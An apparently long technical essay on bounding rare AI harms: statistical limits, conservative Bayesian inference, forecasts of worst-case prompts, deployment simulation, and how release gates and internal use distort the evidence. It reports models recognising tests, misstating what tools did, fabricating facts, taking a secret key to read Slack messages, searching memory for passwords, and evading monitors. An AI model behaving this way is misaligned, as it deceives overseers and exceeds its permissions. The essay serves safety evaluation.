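Suppose a released model has had *n* independent conversations, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a severe harm. The chance that none of them caused one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

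*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. Medical writers have discussed it since 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, and treating that limit as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

A million conversations without a severe harm therefore put the upper limit on the rate at about 3 per million. At that rate, a billion further conversations would produce about 3,000 severe harms, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one per billion would take 3 billion conversations without a severe harm, and by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

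The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm that occurred. When a drug is reported to have no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a developer's monitoring catches 40% of severe harms, the limit becomes 3/(0.4 × *n*), or 7.5 per million, which allows up to 7,500 severe harms in a billion conversations.

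Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of evidence from a clean result by dividing its probability at one harm rate by its probability at half that rate. A ratio near 1 means almost no evidence. For a test of 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.07 for rates of 1% and 0.5%, which strongly favours the lower rate, but 0.77 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. By the same formula, a million clean conversations cannot halve the odds of any rate below about 1.4 per million, compared with half that rate. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

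Tests that better separate dangerous models from safe ones help more than longer tests. Suppose a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts, if a dangerous model would answer 0.1% of those prompts harmfully.

### Which models and uses the limit covers

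The limit of 3 per million applies only to the model that had those conversations, with the safeguards, users and settings it had at the time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same prompt many times at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A developer who changed the temperature could not assume that the old limit still applied.

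When no harm has been recorded, ordinary sampling gives a lower limit of zero on its probability, so an analyst cannot tell a rare danger from an absent one. Nazeri and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by searching for harmful answers that the model could give and adding up their exact probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, but this guarantee covers only one prompt and relies on one judge of what counts as harmful.

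The sample size for a limit on candidates in general is again the number of models. If none of the 14 released models in the invented year caused a severe harm, the 95% upper limit on the share of such models that would cause one is 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 19%. (The shortcut 3/14, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 21%.) This limit covers only models that pass the gate. If all six withheld models could be dangerous, the limit for all 20 candidates is 43%.

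### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually has evidence besides the clean record, such as how carefully the developer built the system. Bayesian inference can combine the two. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people could defend every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from the assessment of safety-critical software, requires only a few statements about the prior and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

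*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor wants to know whether a program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 uses. Before any tests, the assessor is 75% confident that the program meets a stricter target of 1 in 100,000. The assessor doesn't need to specify how that 75% is spread over the failure rates below the stricter target, or how the other 25% is spread over the rates above it.

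Many priors fit this one statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after a clean record. It places the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a program that only just meets the target is less likely to pass every test than one that meets it easily. It places the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because a program that narrowly breaks the limit is more likely to pass than one that breaks it badly. After *n* clean, independent tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

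0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

This reaches 99% after about 39,000 tests.

But the tests may not be independent. A program may pass a long run of them because they were all easy in the same way. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign some probability to such positive correlation. In the worst case, the program is then just over the limit and its tests all pass or all fail together, so it has a 99.99% chance of a clean record however many tests it takes. The table applies their model to the example, first with no doubt about independence and then with 1% doubt.

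| Clean tests | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

With 1% doubt, confidence never reaches 99%, and beyond roughly 55,000 tests each further success lowers it. This is because even the good program in the worst-case prior fails once in 100,000 uses. It should fail about ten times in a million tests, so a perfect record would be very unlikely if the software were good, but unsurprising if the tests could not reveal a failure.

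Salako and Zhao (2022) found that confidence rose and fell in the same way in a companion study of a nuclear plant's protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They considered three assessors who began between 60% and 83% confident that the system met its limit of 1 in 10,000. Each put a 5% probability on positive correlation and another 5% on negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. For all three, confidence grew, peaked and then fell towards zero as clean tests accumulated. The doubts about negative correlation made no noticeable difference.

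Even less doubt can matter. In one case with 100,000 clean tests, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate was 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests were certainly independent. A doubt of 0.35% raised it to 1 in 10. (The paper describes this as a difference of four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,100.)

A few failures can restore confidence, because perfectly correlated tests would never produce a mix of failures and successes. In an example about self-driving cars, confidence that they were as safe as human drivers could approach certainty even after some fatal failures, if the cars then drove enough miles without another. Each failure greatly increased the distance needed, and consecutive failures increased it further. If the initial doubts that the tests were independent were strong enough, no distance was enough.

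An assessor can look for direct evidence against the pessimistic explanations for the absence of severe harms, and should not need one to occur before trusting the rest of the record. Salako and Zhao list two such explanations, that the tests were unrepresentatively easy and that failures went undetected. Both are realistic for AI, since models sometimes recognise tests and monitoring misses some incidents. Planting fake incidents would show whether the monitoring works, and drawing tests from real use would reduce the worry that they were too easy.

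Confidence would not collapse if the program might have no faults. In the example, replacing the target of 1 in 100,000 with perfection makes confidence level off at 98.7%. Salako and Zhao consider that possibility for simple reactor protection software, but reject it for self-driving cars because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning. The same objection applies to language models. A less extreme remedy is to justify some confidence in rates well below the target, which would delay the collapse.

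The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many clean uses would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also be clean. Under a prior that treated every failure rate as equally likely, the answer was 4,602. It rose to 46,861 when the assessor specified only the total probability that this prior gave to each of three ranges. They acknowledge that demonstrating extremely high reliability still requires prior beliefs strong enough to dominate the result, and that assessors need ways to justify them.

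### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

A test that records one answer per prompt misses much of the available evidence, because a model's answers vary. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and help once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces an unwanted behaviour. Prompts that have produced only refusals so far can have very different elicitation probabilities. The highest ones in a small test set indicate how high the highest will be in a larger set.

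The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of many kinds of data follow one of three mathematical forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line

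ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

and extend it to the share they need, such as 1 in 100,000. Along such a line, −log₁₀ *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75 and the developer has tested 1,000 prompts.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
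| 100 (observed) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (observed) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

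The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% of those made from 900 prompts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or similar term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice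 questions. Its average error on the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, these choices may not match what a model does in real work.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers who adapt to a model would break that assumption. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody can check such a forecast before release.

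Estimating a very small probability of a harmful answer by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single answer per request can miss. It tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

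They then used importance sampling, which matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sampled from that version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's probability of harm is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

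Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A developer therefore can't test one version of a dangerous question and assume the result applies to the others.

Finally, they used estimates for a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the chance of a very dangerous prompt among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. Their method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on an AI judge that can make mistakes. So far, it has been used only on single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage.

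### How a gate distorts these methods

An accurate release gate removes the candidates with the most visible warning signs, so the distribution of danger has a thinner tail among released models than among all candidates. For example, 100,000 candidates might each have a danger score, with scores becoming ten times rarer for each additional point.

| Danger score | Candidates | Released |
|---|---|---|
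| Below 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 to 3 | 900 | 90 |
| Above 3 | 100 | 0 |

Among released models, 4.9% score above 1 and 0.095% score above 2, a 51-fold drop. An analyst who assumes another 51-fold drop will forecast that about 1 model in 54,000 scores above 3. The true figure is 1 in 1,000 for all candidates and 1 in 54 for the withheld ones, which the analyst most wants to know about. For the withheld models, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 1,000, and real data would be far too sparse to reveal the error.

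A gate can also distort the forecast for a single model if the developer trains on the test prompts that came closest to causing harm. Suppose training lowers the highest of the 1,000 elicitation probabilities in the earlier example to 1 in 10,000. The line through the two observed points becomes flat, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is also 1 in 10,000. If the training fixed only the test prompts, the true figure is still about 1 in 49. The developer should therefore make the forecast from new prompts after the last round of training.

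For conservative Bayesian inference, the main problem is that the assessor has less reason to start out confident in a withheld model. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work that bases confidence in a new system on evidence that it is no worse than an old one. A developer can seldom make that argument for a model it stopped because the model looked worse. If the assessor in the example began with 30% confidence instead of 75%, reaching 99% would take about 60,000 failure-free independent tests instead of 39,000. Because a withheld model has no outside use, those tests would have to come from simulations or internal work.

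A gate does not filter out harms it cannot detect. Suppose 5% of candidates would secretly falsify results during projects lasting several weeks, but the gate's tests last only an hour. If this tendency is unrelated to anything the gate does test, about 5% of released models and 5% of withheld models will have it. The released models are then a fair sample for this harm, so the 19% limit from 14 clean records also applies to withheld models.

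That is encouraging only if monitoring in everyday use can detect what the gate missed. Customers may also fail to notice a falsified result that went undetected in an hour-long test. The harm may also be related to a trait the gate screens for. If the gate stops models for their hacking ability, and better hackers are also better at hiding falsified work, the withheld models will be worse than the released ones in both respects.

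### When near misses can stand in for harms

Road-safety researchers also have too few severe events, so they use near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Researchers therefore measure how close each one came to a crash, for example by the number of seconds before two vehicles would have collided. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how they then fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero seconds, which represents a crash.

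Suppose that each year at a junction, road users come within 1.5 seconds of colliding 1,000 times, within 1 second 100 times and within half a second 10 times. If the count keeps falling tenfold with each half second, the junction will have about one crash a year. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that this approach needs neither crash records nor a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. But it does assume that near misses and crashes lie on a single scale of severity, as *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states.

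The assumption is reasonable for some AI incidents. An agent that breaks into a test server and one that breaks into a hospital may follow the same steps, and the outcome depends on which machine the agent could reach. A refused request for help with a chemical weapon is a much weaker proxy for an attack, because most people who ask may be curious or testing the model, and a real attack also needs materials and skill. The number of such refusals could double without any change in the number of attackers.

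Safeguards can also change the share of dangerous attempts that end in harm. Suppose a released model tries to break into outside systems 200 times in a year, and its filters stop all but 1 in 100 attempts. The developer records 198 near misses and 2 harms. A withheld model that made the same 200 attempts behind weaker filters that let through 1 in 5 would cause 40 harms, but an analyst who applied the released model's ratio would expect 2.

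Selecting or training models against near misses can also have the opposite effect, making near misses understate the risk of harm. A gate that stops every model that makes clumsy, obvious break-in attempts will still pass models that rarely try and models that try without being noticed. If recorded near misses fall from 198 to 20 while harms stay at 2, the old ratio would predict only 0.2 harms, and safety would wrongly appear to have improved tenfold.

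Near misses are most useful when they come from the withheld model, before the developer has trained it to avoid them. For example, early versions of Mythos Preview searched computer memory for passwords during internal use. To relate such attempts to outside use, the developer would need to record each one, how far it got, and whether it ended because the model stopped, the safeguards blocked it or a member of staff intervened. An attempt that only a member of staff stopped could have caused harm if a customer had been using the model without watching it.

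## Observing withheld models directly

A developer can still run a model it has withheld and record what the model does. It can have the model answer recorded conversations, watch it work for staff or selected partners, or release it to a small group chosen by lottery. Replaying conversations puts nobody at risk but only imitates real use. A limited release lets the developer observe real use, but it exposes the model's users to some of the risk that withholding the model is meant to prevent.

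### Replaying recorded conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a large test of deployment simulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the model then in use and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader with fixed instructions looks for known kinds. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If the company releases the model, the same grader checks real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the two rates.

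Write *r*(*X*→*Y*) for the rate of some misbehaviour when candidate *X* continues conversations that people had with the older model *Y*, and *r*(*X*) for the rate when *X* is really in use. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast error splits into two parts:

log *r*(*X*→*Y*) − log *r*(*X*) = [log *r*(*X*→*Y*) − log *r*(*X*→*X*)] + [log *r*(*X*→*X*) − log *r*(*X*)].

The first bracket is the error from using old conversations, since people may bring different requests to a new model. The second is the error from the simulated environment, which may, for example, handle web searches differently from the real service. Measuring either error requires *r*(*X*→*X*), which is computed from real conversations with *X*, and a withheld model has none from general use.

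The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims about having finished a task. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of real use, and anyone planning serious misuse could easily avoid being included in the data.

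### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI usually judges this with adversarial prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on disallowed content, in cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any adversarial prompt, so the prompts gave no direction.

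The simulation did less well against the much simpler assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). These four categories show why the result was mixed.

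| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Knowingly fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about 3. For false claims about tools, the simulation predicted a threefold rise that assuming no change would have missed.

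GPT-5.4 resembled its predecessor in many respects, which favours a forecast of no change. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of 11 categories. Accuracy in these cases matters more for withheld models, because developers often withhold a model for behaving differently from the last one. But 11 categories of one model's behaviour, several of them probably related, are weak evidence.

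Across all the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. Without that source of error, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since replaced.

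The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts also affects how far to trust them. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors, which produced the third and final version. The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates by a statistically significant margin in any of the three versions. It forecast rates significantly better than the adversarial prompts in the second version, but only just significantly in the final one, which the researchers do not treat as confirmation.

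A simulation can also turn up problems that nobody thought to test for. The audit would have caught calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 introduced, before release, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. In about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the audit found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

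OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse requires the rare-event methods or targeted tests. Sampling extra conversations of the kind likely to cause problems, and giving each less weight in the final rate, would let the simulation measure somewhat rarer behaviour. This cannot help if the danger comes from requests that people never made to the older model.

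### Whether models recognise the simulation

The simulation uses real messages, so it should look less like a test. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For standard tests of safety and ability, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. (The real conversations that they mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.)

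Even if a model can identify a test when asked, it may not think about being tested otherwise, so the researchers also read GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model considered how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real replies and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% to 76% of cases in tests designed to tempt models into scheming or cheating.

These results come from a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new candidate has to continue another model's conversation, and the style of that conversation may reveal the simulation. The pre-release simulation of Astra gave less reassuring results, though it involved coding tasks with simulated tools.

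### Simulating tools as well as conversations

An AI agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or contact other computers. Giving an unreleased model access to real systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

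A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was run on simulated continuations of its own old sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones.

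OpenAI used the same approach for Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were run on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's sessions (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged session, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, when the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it had about half as many severe flags overall.

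Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but this is only a rough comparison because several models produced them. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as the real ones 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This rules out the simplest explanation for the improvement, that Astra behaved better only when it said it suspected a test, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

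A company can therefore forecast how a candidate model will behave at work before anyone outside the company uses it. The Astra result is more reliable as a comparison between two models on identical tasks than as an estimate of the absolute rate, because the 0.063% figure also depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how well the simulated tools matched real ones.

### A version for outside researchers

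Outsiders can't normally see a company's customer conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats. Forecasts based on the replies missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

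Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models and identified where it fails. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as misstating what a tool did, as for the rest. WildChat has few conversations like that. About two thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

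An outside researcher usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader needs the reasoning to see that the model was unsure.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations and had an OpenAI model judge every reply. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, on the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether WildChat conversations reveal signs of serious misalignment or whether both rankings mostly reflect ordinary quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

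Outsiders can use WildChat's public conversations instead of private ones, but they still need access to the model to send it messages, which is impossible if a company keeps the model internal. A regulator could require that access without asking for any customer data. The test would then give a rough rate of common chat misbehaviour, probably accurate enough to reveal a tenfold difference between a withheld model and a released one. It would be a poor guide to how the withheld model would behave as an agent.

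### A validation limited to released models

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against general use only for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because OpenAI released all three. The last step of their method applies only "if the model is released". The evidence that deployment simulation works therefore comes only from released models, as do the field data that the simulation is meant to supplement.

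The method could be less accurate for withheld models for several reasons. People would use a much more capable model in new ways, so old conversations would be less representative of its real use. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold after a sudden jump in what models can do. A withheld model may also be better at recognising a simulation, as Astra was better at this than Sol. And it may be withheld because of a skill such as hacking, and a forecast of invented facts or hateful replies is of very little use in judging that skill.

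Checking forecasts only against released models can mislead developers once they use those forecasts to decide on releases, as OpenAI says it has begun to do. Suppose ten candidates would each misbehave in 20 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecasts half that rate, 10, for five of them and twice that rate, 40, for the other five, and the developer releases only models with a forecast below 30. Every released model then has a forecast of 10 and a true rate of 20. The developer might conclude that the simulation always gives half the true rate and start doubling its forecasts. That would raise the forecast for the five withheld models from 40, already twice the true rate, to 80.

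The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 categories and too high in 7. This kind of selection cannot explain the pattern, because the researchers made the final forecasts after the release. The gap could easily be due to chance, or the faults in the simulated environment may have caused it. A developer that lets forecasts influence its decisions should still expect them to look too optimistic when it checks them against released models.

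To check the method on withheld models, a developer would have to record a forecast for every candidate before deciding whether to release it, and then observe some of the withheld ones in real use. Internal use offers the best opportunity. The developer could simulate a candidate on staff tasks, let staff use it, and apply the same grader to the real sessions, whether or not the model was later released. At Astra's simulated rate of 0.063%, 10,000 real sessions would contain about six severe flags, which is enough to detect a tenfold error in the forecast but often not a twofold one.

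Old releases could provide a second check. Some models that a company released years ago would fail its release gate today. The company could simulate their release using only the conversations available before each release, and compare the forecasts with what happened. These models would fail because of old weaknesses, so this check would be less informative about a candidate withheld for a new ability.

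Someone outside the company would also have to confirm that no candidate had dropped out of the comparison. Arrangements that might allow this began in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, studying the alignment of models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another group's plan to spend six weeks examining how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI signed up four such assessors in all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An assessor checking for missing candidates would need the full register, the dated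 forecasts and the logs of internal use.

### What internal use can show

Companies often use a new model internally well before releasing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Internal use can therefore provide data on real outcomes even for models that are never released.

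The record of internal use is still filtered. OpenAI now requires a model in Astra's class to pass alignment tests before staff may use it, and restricts that use at first. A model that fails those tests produces no internal record either. Internal testing acts as a more lenient filter than the public release decision, since it lets through some models that will be withheld from the public.

Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss, as it did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single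 actions. It then restored limited access and, by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. As with Fable 5, an analyst should treat the periods before and after the suspension separately.

Staff, however, are unusual users. Few want to hurt anyone with the model, they know its weaknesses, and they mostly use it for programming and research. As Delaney and colleagues explain, internal models may also have access to training systems, security controls and the company's own code. The same mistake could do far more damage there than in a customer's chat window. Staff use can therefore make a model look less prone to misuse than it would be in public, but make its mistakes look more dangerous. For this reason, OpenAI treats its Astra simulation as evidence mainly about internal risk, and warns against using it as a direct measure of safety outside the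 company.

An internal record is useful only if the company keeps enough detail. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting what staff use the model for, what permissions it has, how the company monitors it, and every instance of worrying behaviour, with a deliberately low threshold for inclusion. To calculate rates, an analyst also needs the hours of use for each type of task.

### Reweighting internal use

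If the model does different work inside and outside the company, the analyst can calculate an incident rate for each type of task and then average those rates using the outside mix:

outside rate = sum over tasks of (share of outside hours) × (internal incident rate).

Suppose a company's staff use a withheld model for 2 million hours and six serious incidents occur, a rate of 3 per million hours. The company expects its customers to use the model mostly for office work.

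| Task | Internal hours | Incidents | Incidents per million hours | Expected share of outside hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1,600,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 30% |
| Data analysis | 360,000 | 1 | 2.8 | 20% |
| Email, purchases and other office work | 40,000 | 1 | 25 | 50% |

The reweighted rate is

0.30 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 2.8 + 0.50 × 25 = 13.8 per million hours,

more than four times the raw rate. But 12.5 of the 13.8 comes from a single incident. If that incident had not happened, the estimate would be 1.3. A 95% interval for one observed incident runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the rate for office work alone could be anywhere from 0.6 to 139 per million hours. The company could narrow this cheaply by asking more of its staff to use the model for office work, whereas another million hours of programming would hardly help.

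Reweighting assumes that a given task is equally risky whoever sets it. As with near misses, an analyst should also count attempts that only a member of staff stopped. Safeguards need a separate correction, which an analyst could make by replaying the internal incidents with the customer safeguards switched on. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. If the customer safeguards would have stopped four of the six invented incidents, the analyst could recalculate the table with the other two. The analyst should replay each incident several times, because the model may act differently each time.

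Reweighting again fails when internal use includes no cases of a kind that outside use would include. If 1% of the hours of outside use would come from people trying to commit fraud, and no staff member does that, internal use provides no rate for fraud, and the analyst has to use tests in which someone poses as a fraudster.

### Giving selected partners access

Restricted access, as with Mythos Preview, gives the model to users outside the company whom the developer has chosen because it trusts them. They are also likely to be more skilled than ordinary customers. Their record can show whether the model damages a client's systems by accident and how useful it is to experts, but not how many people would misuse it after a general release, because the developer has excluded almost everyone who might.

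An analyst can reweight partners' use by task, as with staff, and then compare the two groups. If the model causes 25 incidents per million hours of office work among staff and 24 among partners, the analyst can be more confident that the figure reflects the model rather than the setting in which it is used. If the rate among partners is 100, something about their systems, permissions or supervision affects it, and the rate among ordinary customers may be different again. The analyst can roughly estimate the public rate by multiplying the partners' rate by the ratio of the previous model's public rate to its partner rate, provided the developer chose similar partners for both models and the safeguards did not change.

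### Releasing some borderline models by lottery

A developer can also observe the missing outcomes by releasing a few models that it would normally withhold. This is called exploration. It can cause harm if a model turns out to be dangerous, but what the developer learns may improve later decisions.

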